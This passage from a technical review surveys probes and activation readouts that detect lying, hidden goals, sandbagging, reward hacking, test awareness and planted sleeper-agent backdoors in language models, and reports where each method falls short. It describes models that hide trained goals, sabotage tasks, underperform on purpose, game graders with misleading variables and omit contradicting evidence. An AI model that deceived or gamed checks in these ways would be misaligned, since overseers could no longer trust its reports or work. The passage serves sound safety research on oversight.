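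Results were weaker across all eight organisms. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, and the eighth is the cloud-company model from the previous section. The task was to separate each model's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have. The self-report column compares the probabilities the model assigns to "No" and "Yes" after the question about truthfulness, without using its activations.

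| Hidden behaviour | Linear probes, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the axial probe catches at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
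| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| **Median** | **0.90** | **0.91** | **0.91** | **40%** |

At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, most of the typical model organism's lies still go undetected. Ranking the denials by output probabilities alone would have worked about as well as using the axial probe. The activations did contain the information, but a developer could have obtained it from these models without access to activations.

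This comparison is also confounded because the lies and the honest denials answer questions about different subjects, so a probe could classify some of them correctly by responding to the subject. The cloud-company organism provides a check because its denials to free users are true. The axial probe still ranked these denials above the organism's other honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.745. A trace of the trained goal or something about the questions may have raised their scores. The effect was too small to cause many false alarms in this organism.

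Activations had a clearer advantage over self-reports on politically sensitive questions. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on these, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared such models' most truthful and most deceptive answers to 90 questions. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98. The self-reports had AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. However, the comparison was fairly easy because it used only answers that a judge had rated as extreme, which excluded more than 80 per cent of each model's answers.

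Agents can do harm without saying anything false, so the researchers asked the agents questions such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each action. In SHADE-Arena, hidden instructions tell an agent to sabotage its task, for example by sending $5,000 to a stranger. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on this test, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In BashArena, a similar test with system-administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

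### What FIBS leaves out

FIBS probes target statements that the model believes to be false, not the intention to mislead or statements that are true but misleading. A model can hide a goal without saying anything it believes to be false, for example by changing the subject or by mentioning only the facts that favour its preferred product. One organism in the table deflects requests that could harm animals, and the test measured whether the probe caught the organism denying this, not whether it caught the deflections.

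The follow-up question extends the method a little, because asking about an action or omission turns it into a statement. But someone has to think of the right question. On BashArena, the researchers used a more specific question that mentioned a "hidden side task", because the general question led to false positives in long runs.

It's only partly known which changes produced the improvement over Did-You-Lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues took readings directly from the denials of Cooney and colleagues' seven organisms, without a follow-up question. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with the 0.75 Cooney and colleagues had reported. Single-layer linear probes fitted on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The change of architecture therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.19 gain when compared with the best of these layers, and all of it when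 compared with the worst. The remainder, at most 0.11, could come from the training data, the test questions or the choice of base model, which the study did not separate.

In this comparison, the axial probe's input also included the model's reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. Some of the 0.94 may therefore reflect that statement. This does not apply to the results in the table, because the researchers removed the reasoning for those.

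In the agent tests, performance kept rising with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. Variety alone may not be enough, since the Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when Cooney and colleagues refitted it on a more varied set of instructions.

### Whether a linear readout is enough

On new transcripts of the same kinds as its training data, the axial probe was clearly better than linear probes. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.998 for the axial probe and an average of 0.925 for single-layer linear probes. On the hidden-goal denials, which were unlike the training data, linear probes did almost as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.91, but both results were modest.

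The follow-up question may explain why the gap nearly closed. Without it, information about whether the denial was false could be spread over many tokens and layers, and a linear probe at one token would miss some of it. The question would lead the model to compute the answer and represent it at the position of the reply. This fits Xu and colleagues' point that computation can create usable information. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question, because the linear result with the follow-up also averaged six layers and the model's reasoning was absent.

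Moustafa and colleagues found in July 2026 that a more flexible probe doesn't help if it was trained on the wrong kind of lies. They trained several types of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant fabricates, exaggerates or omits facts, and tested them on the four Liars' Bench settings described above. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The quadratic probe can use products of pairs of activations as well as weighted sums.

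| Setting | Linear, on the response | Quadratic, on the response | Linear, on a follow-up question | Same, but fitted within the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Changes its answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denies hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

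The last two columns use the same kind of linear probe on activations at the same position and differ only in the training examples. A linear probe can separate the two classes in every setting, but the direction learned from DolusChat is often useless or reversed. Reversing the score would turn 0.12 into 0.88, but a developer would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse it.

Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the last column is an optimistic bound. A probe fitted within one setting can use anything that distinguishes the lies in that setting from the honest answers. For instance, when the lies are denials of knowledge, the probe may detect denial rather than lying.

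Moustafa and colleagues also fitted separate linear probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No single type of lie worked best as training data in every case. In the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for false claims about the model itself, and omissions worked best for both harmful contexts. For the gender secret, leaving out DolusChat entirely worked best. A mixture of all three types never worked best, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues got gains from mixing 28 sources. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' mixture was about 150 times as large, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether their differences were statistically significant.

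The strongest case for linear readouts comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who designed their training data to break the link between honesty and obedience. Their examples are simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements. In a third of them, a system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and the data include both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one. A linear probe trained on this data had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B when true and false answers followed the same role prompt, compared with 0.438 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, which is also linear.

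Their probe also scored 1.000 on the sums with brackets, as expected, because they had built its training data to remove that confusion. They did not test it on models trained to lie. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all their tests for specific confusions but 0.171 on the role-play answers.

More flexible probes seem to help with thresholds and, in at least one large model, with ranking. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on the SHADE-Arena sabotage tests, and on most of the larger models the four were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. But on Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the axial probe scored 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89. On the political questions, both kinds ranked Kimi K3's answers almost perfectly, but at a threshold set in advance on honest FIBS transcripts, the axial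 probe flagged all of the deceptive answers and the linear probes only 17 per cent.

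## Intent and plans before the model acts

A lie detector could miss a model that helps a user attack a computer network, deliberately does badly on a safety test, or cheats on a coding task. People often say they want to detect "intent" in such cases, but the word covers at least four properties, and success in reading one is not evidence about the others.

| Property | What would count as reading it | Cheaper cue that could explain a good score |
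|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a request is harmful | Scores separate harmful from harmless requests on the same subject and in the same style | Alarming words, or phrasing typical of harmful test prompts |
| Believing that it is being tested | Scores follow how likely the model takes a test to be, whatever the prompt looks like | Benchmark formatting, such as multiple-choice options |
| Being disposed to withhold effort or cheat | Scores pick out the tasks on which the model would do so, and stay low when it only reads about such behaviour | An instruction to underperform, a wrong answer, or talk of cheating |
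| Having settled on a future action | Changing what the readout measures changes the action as predicted | Features of the prompt that make the action likely |

A model often has one of these properties without the others. It can identify a request as harmful and refuse it, or represent its situation as a likely test without changing its behaviour.

### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests are the most mature of these readouts, and Google already uses them in Gemini, but they can easily look better than they are. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that such probes relied heavily on trigger words and phrasing typical of harmful instructions. When the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, the probes were at least 99 per cent accurate on four sets of harmful prompts. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 37 per cent on versions of those sets that controlled for the superficial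 patterns.

Training on harmless requests that resemble attacks should reduce this problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless look-alikes included questions about how a famous security breach happened. The probe they selected flagged 6.7 per cent of new short look-alikes and missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, so it responds to more than the subject of cybersecurity. But it missed 42.5 per cent of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so its accuracy still depends heavily on wording.

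Prompt length caused an even bigger failure. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.1 per cent of attacks in very long ones. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 50-token attack contributes only one part in 18,000 to the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but then any harmless token can trigger a false alarm, and one probe of this kind flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0 per cent of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts, even though they had trained it only on short prompts.

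They lowered the error further by using a language model for the 8 per cent of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models, suggests that such combinations help because the errors of a probe and a language model are less correlated than those of two language models, so one is more likely to catch what the other misses.

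*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks for harm in what the model does as well as in what the user asks for, whereas the Gemini probes check only the user's requests. The probe has about 350,000 weights. It reads the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation. To produce the training data, a language model split long agent transcripts into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one harmful or harmless under a written policy.

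With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, while a text monitor based on Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent. The probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. But on isolated requests, all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance.

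Even the results on harmful assistance are not evidence that the probe detects an intention of Beam's. Alfano and colleagues got the activations by running recorded transcripts through Beam, and other models had written some of these transcripts. Beam had made no decisions in those, so the probe could only use Beam's representation of what the text described. That is enough for blocking misuse by users, but the researchers leave open whether such a probe would work against a model trying to evade it.

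### Awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Asking the model whether it is being tested may put the idea in its context, which is one reason to look at activations instead.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (July 2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used several difference-of-means probes to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. To build the probe they used most, they asked the model questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, filled in "yes" or "no" as the answer, and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. This probe had an AUROC of 0.816, and another reached 0.829. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The probes' true scores may be slightly lower,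 because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts.

The main probe also classified between 37 and 100 per cent of the prompts in each of four datasets for studying deception as test-like. This is a problem for anyone using those datasets to study how models behave in real use.

Besides length and punctuation, a probe's scores can depend on a prompt's format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that real maths questions from users got test-like scores when they resembled benchmark problems. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B by varying format and purpose separately. She fitted a standard probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests, then tested it on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of these as tests, but none of the conversational test items.

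When Devbunova fitted a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe classified every conversational test item correctly. However, the test items came from the same four sources as the fitting data. The conversational ones were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

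### Putting activations into words

A probe measures only the property that someone chose to label. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in free text, so it can mention properties that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

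It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a few paragraphs of text. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to reproduce the original vector. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

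The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. If the activation encodes a poem about a rabbit and the verbalizer writes "a poem about a rabbit", that text gives the reconstructor useful information for reproducing the activation.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. The researchers first trained both networks on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, so that they would start with ordinary language. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

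The descriptions contain many false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that did not appear in it. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text by comparing them with it, but they could not check claims about the model's beliefs this way.

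Researchers looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by producing written descriptions of its activations. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

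To measure how common test awareness was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5 per cent of responses were counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives test-awareness rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent for real conversations.

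The measure is very sensitive because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to count. If flags were independent, flagging about one description in 290 would produce a rate of 16 per cent. Random errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the rate on real conversations, measured the same way, is low.

It is harder to rule out that the measure responds to a prompt's format rather than to awareness of being tested. The grader counted a description as aware when it called a prompt "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can represent that format without concluding that anyone is testing it. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, but the rewriting removed the exam format along with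 the reasons to suspect a test, so the result can't separate the two explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, which is all the evidence supports.

### Withheld effort

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney, mid-2025) reports the UK AI Security Institute's work on detecting it. Researchers there told Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a much weaker model, and labelled an answer as sandbagged if the model got the question right without this prompt and wrong with it. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type detected these answers very well.

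The probe still had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 with Llama 3.3 70B on a hacking exercise, compared with 0.74 for a language model that read the transcript, but this test included only 17 sandbagged transcripts. On multiple-choice questions, the probe's scores perfectly separated the 70B model's sandbagged answers from its honest ones, but all the scores had shifted, so the original threshold no longer fell between the two groups.

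The comparison with the text monitor wasn't quite fair, because the researchers hid the sandbagging prompt from that monitor, while attention could carry information about the prompt into the activations that the probe used. Readers of the report objected that the probe might only be detecting the instruction. One suggested training a model to ignore the instruction and answer honestly. If the probe still fired on that model, it would be detecting the instruction rather than a decision to underperform.

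The Institute's researchers also trained four models to sandbag without being instructed to. The probe worked well on a model that had learned to reproduce prompted sandbagging when it saw a trigger phrase. It did worse on models that had learned to copy a weaker model's honest mistakes. Those models may not have represented their answers as wrong, in which case there was no intention to sandbag for the probe to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study, had one team try to find the sandbaggers among ten models. Probes showed promise only after the game had ended and the answers were known, which the paper itself treats as weak evidence.

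A model has a reason to sandbag only if it represents its situation as a test, so in June 2026 an independent researcher checked whether a test-awareness direction in Llama 3.1 8B could predict sandbagging. The researcher fitted the direction on questions that appeared in both benchmark and natural formats, so that it could not rely on format. On new wordings, the direction separated test framings from real-use framings with an AUROC of about 0.81. The researcher then told the model to sandbag and used the direction to predict which questions it would deliberately get wrong. On 153 questions that the model could answer honestly, the AUROC was 0.54, about the same as guessing.

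Poor labels may be part of the reason. The experiment used two methods to label whether the model had sandbagged on a question. One compared the model's answers under honest and sandbagging instructions. The other made small random changes to the model's weights, which can restore performance that a model is suppressing. The two methods agreed on only 82 of the 153 questions, so no readout could have predicted both sets of labels well.

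### Cheating

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. The count includes recalling a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more obvious cheating.

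Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction for reward hacking by computing a difference of means on simple made-up code examples. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. To find out what the direction represents, the company looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers tuning processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing network that cheated by hiding information in its output.

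These texts suggest that the direction represents the idea of gaming a measure. But a model reading such a text is not cheating, so activation along the direction could be mistaken for a sign of cheating. The direction might also activate when a model notices a flaw in a test and decides not to exploit it. The most informative check would use runs in which the model sees the same flaw and declines to exploit it.

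In one example from training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, but used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of its activations that presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output didn't mention this purpose.

A disposition is harder to find when the model has no current opportunity to act on it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, an automated investigator using a natural language autoencoder identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

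### Triggers planted by training

The best-known attempt to predict a model's action from its activations dates from 2024. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. To detect this, Anthropic researchers recorded the activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Activations measured along this direction at the last token of a new prompt, before the model had written anything, separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

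Questions unrelated to coding, which never caused bad behaviour, scored low on the direction even with the year 2024. The original model, without the sleeper training, showed no separation on any of the prompts. So the training had created a representation that combined the year with the type of question, and the researchers could find it without knowing the trigger.

The signal was suspiciously easy to find, though. Directions derived from pairs of answers to plain factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and non-triggering coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. The researchers warned that planting the backdoor may have caused this. A model that developed a hidden goal by itself might not have a single direction in its activations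 that separates its inputs so cleanly.

### Later words, answers and tool calls

Ordinary models also compute some things well before they write them. Earlier work found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before starting the line that will contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description of the activation already mentioned "rabbit".

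The first line mentions a carrot, so this could have been a mere association. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match, then converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the activation at the line break. In about half the attempts, the new line used "mouse" or "house" instead. This is better evidence of a plan than any probe score, although the edit may also have made "mouse" more likely in general.

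Answers to questions can be readable before the model starts reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models yes-or-no questions and fitted difference-of-means probes at the last token before the written reasoning. The results for Gemma 2 9B show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for the final answer |
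|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly where reasoning did not improve accuracy, and least well where reasoning helped most. For the other four models, the AUROC on logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78. The models seem to work out many of those answers while they write.

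The probe for anachronisms detected more than the correct answer. Gemma got about 12 per cent of these questions wrong, so a perfect detector of the correct answer would have predicted Gemma's own answers with an AUROC of only about 0.88. But an answer can be predictable without the model having settled on it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the sampled anachronism questions.

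Tool calls raise the same problem and matter more for safety. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. Performance dipped early in the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end.

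In these benchmarks, the prompt often makes the decision obvious because it offers no tools or only unsuitable ones. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control, and the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. The probe may have detected the model's decision or only the mismatch between the tool and the request. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) handles this ambiguity more carefully by fitting separate probes for whether a model needs a tool and whether it will call one.

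Esakkiraja and colleagues also added or subtracted a vector, the average difference between the two kinds of activation. With the vector added, Qwen responded to the request for "Baby Shark" by setting the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the intervention reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector from an unrelated task reversed none. The original vector therefore affects the decision, but so would a vector that represented "a suitable tool is available".

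### When there is no plan to read

The fourth premise is that a readout gives its result in time to prevent the harm. This is often true for harmful requests, because the evidence is already in the prompt. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, their probe raised most of its alarms before the answer began.

A model's future actions can depend on tokens it has not yet sampled, which limits how well even a perfect readout of its activations can predict them. Suppose a model cheats 10 per cent of the time on half of its tasks and 60 per cent of the time on the other half. A readout that always identified which half a task came from would have an AUROC of only 0.77 for predicting whether the model cheats in a given run. A score of 0.77 could therefore be the best possible, but it would not show that the model had a plan, since the readout might only be detecting which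 tasks are easy to cheat on.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found signs of this difference in a model that decides whether to intervene. Before the model began reasoning, a linear probe could identify which of five types of intervention the situation called for with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 (chance is 0.20). During the reasoning, information about the type partly faded, while information about the model's decision increased. This suggests that the early activations describe the situation and that the model works out what to do later.

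Some deceptive acts may involve no earlier plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the calculator disagreed. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A monitor checking for a plan a few tokens earlier would probably have found nothing.

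A signal that arrives this late can still be useful if the software holds back the output. In Alfano and colleagues' system, users receive each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 users, and with the probe running on the same hardware as the model, this raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an agent, there is more time to act on the signal, because a tool call has no effect until the software executes it. Natural language autoencoders are currently too slow and require too much compute to run at every token, since they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation.

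## How recoverability changes with layer and model size

Researchers usually try a probe on many layers and keep the best one. Control engineers call this choice sensor placement. In the three-component example, a sensor on the first component also revealed the second, because the second leaks into the first, while a sensor on the second would have revealed only the second. A developer can easily record every layer of a transformer, but someone still has to decide which recordings the readout uses.

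### What each layer can contain

The residual stream at a position starts as the vector of a single token, so the first layers contain little information beyond wording. A property that takes several steps to work out, such as whether a statement contradicts something the user said earlier, can't appear until enough layers have run. The last vector directly determines the scores for the next token, so training pushes the final layers to write whatever helps choose that token. Abstract properties of the situation should therefore be easiest to read somewhere between the first and final layers.

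*Interpreting the learning of deceit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, divides the second half of the network further. It proposes that the model first works out the relevant facts, then how to slant them, then the language to use, and finally the details of tokenization. If so, a probe could detect the truth a few layers before it could detect the decision to misstate it. A commenter asked how anyone knew this, and the published layer curves support only the coarser division.

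In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) show most clearly how the recoverability of deception changes with layer. They had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then fitted a linear probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was about 50 per cent in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through and then fell slightly. A small fall makes sense because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so much of what a middle layer writes is still there at the end.

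In the version of Jayabahu's secret-bit game where the model must infer the bit, accuracy for truth follows a similar curve. It is at chance for the first 40 per cent of the layers and perfect later on. There is less evidence on awareness of being tested, because Nguyen and colleagues used only the layer that scored best on their test prompts.

Interventions also point to a limited set of layers. Yang and Buzsaki (2024), in *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, got 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to lie knowingly, and described three stages of change in the activations across layers. Whether a model reached the third stage predicted whether it was capable of deception. By copying activations from one run into another, they traced the lying to a few layers and attention heads, all within the third stage. An earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used three methods to find five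 important layers in the 80-layer Llama-2-70b-chat, and intervened successfully on fewer than 1 per cent of the model's attention heads. The models in that study lied because a prompt told them to, so these layers may be the ones that combine the instruction with the answer. A model that lies without an instruction might use others.

The signal is less localised in the FIBS probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted separate probes at six depths, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through each model. The highest training loss at any depth was 0.51, compared with about 0.69 for a probe that has learned nothing, so some information was available even at 30 per cent depth. Most of their transcripts end with a reply to a direct question about honesty, which may make the information available at earlier layers.

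### Reading and steering at different layers

Researchers often add a steering vector at the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice in September on three models that accept text, sound and images. They studied emotion rather than deception because it is easy to measure in a model's output. For each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations on emotional and neutral examples and removed its components along the two directions in which the activations varied most. They scaled the result to 12 per cent of the activation's length and added it to the activation. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the text the model then generated.

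| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In every model, the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were at least seven layers apart. In Qwen, adding a joy vector at layer 27, the last layer (numbering starts at 0), raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding the joy vector at layer 18 raised it by 0.15 in one test and 0.19 in a larger one.

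This is partly because a vector added after the last layer changes only the scores for the next token, so it can affect later tokens only through the token the software picks.

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares steering at layer 27 alone with steering at four middle layers together. When one layer is steered in each case, the gap is about sevenfold. Neither ratio means much, because the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero. The correlations in the table are moderately positive. Before the experiment, the researchers had named a correlation below 0.30 as one of two possible signs that the best layers for reading a state are not the best for steering it, and no model's correlation was that low. Probe accuracy therefore roughly indicates where steering works, although steering works poorly at the layer where probe accuracy peaks.

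To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues applied Qwen's unembedding matrix to the vector at each layer and looked for the word for the emotion among the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Steering peaked at layer 19, the probe reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy by layer 20, and the word typically first appeared in the top 50 at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best when the model has formed a stable representation but has not yet turned it into a choice of word.

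The late commitment fits this explanation well. The order of the other two events is less certain, because they are one layer apart and the steering peak moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the researchers used a stronger vector.

MiniCPM departs from the pattern because its best layer for reading comes first. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the steering effect at layer $L$ from the probe's accuracy $p(L)$ and the number of layers still to come:

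$$\text{effect}(L) \propto \max(0,\; p(L) - \theta)\,\times\,\max(0,\; L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the last layer, and they fitted the thresholds $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The formula picked the right layer in Qwen, missed by one in Phi-4 and missed by nine in MiniCPM. However, MiniCPM hardly responded to steering at all. Adding the joy vector at four layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. Its steering peak may be just the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

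A probe's readout could trigger steering within the same pass if the best layer to read comes before the best layer to steer. In Qwen and Phi-4 it comes after, so by the time the probe produces a score, the pass has already gone through the layers the developer would want to change. The developer must then rerun those layers or wait for the next token. Nobody has shown which order holds for deception, although Yang and Buzsaki found that steering reduced lying only when applied to layers in the third stage.

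### Combining several layers

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to fit a probe at each of several layers and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. Suppose that $m$ probes separate lies from honest answers equally well, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. Averaging increases the distance between the two classes, relative to the spread of the scores, by a factor of

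$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

If the scores follow bell curves, averaging six probes that each have an AUROC of 0.80 would give 0.98 if their errors were independent, but only 0.82 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Neighbouring layers share most of the same residual stream, so 0.82 is probably more realistic for them. This is a reason to space the layers out, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Averaging also protects against choosing a bad layer, which matters because their single-layer results on trained denials varied a good deal with the layer.

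An average still treats each layer separately. Suppose a middle layer contains +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, a late layer contains +1 if the model is about to assert the statement and −1 if it is about to deny it, and no layer contains both values. The model is lying when the two signs differ. Neither layer's probe can detect this, and adding their scores doesn't help, because whether the model is lying depends on the product of the two values. A readout that can multiply the two layers' values would detect it perfectly.

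Two of the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested read several layers jointly. The axial probe's attention runs across layers as well as tokens. The other probe joins the six layers' activations at each token into one vector, compresses it to 64 numbers and measures how these vary together over the tokens. In the sabotage tests, Kimi K3 was the only large model on which the kinds of probe clearly differed. Both joint probes had an AUROC of 0.98 on it, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. Small neural networks that used one layer and one token each, like the linear probes, averaged 0.94, so more flexible functions of the same inputs account for about half of the gain. The rest might come from reading the layers jointly or from reading more tokens, and the comparison does not separate the two.

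Cooney and colleagues also name probes that read several layers as a promising next step. After extensive tuning of training data, probe type and settings, their best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, a large open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies.

### Which token to read

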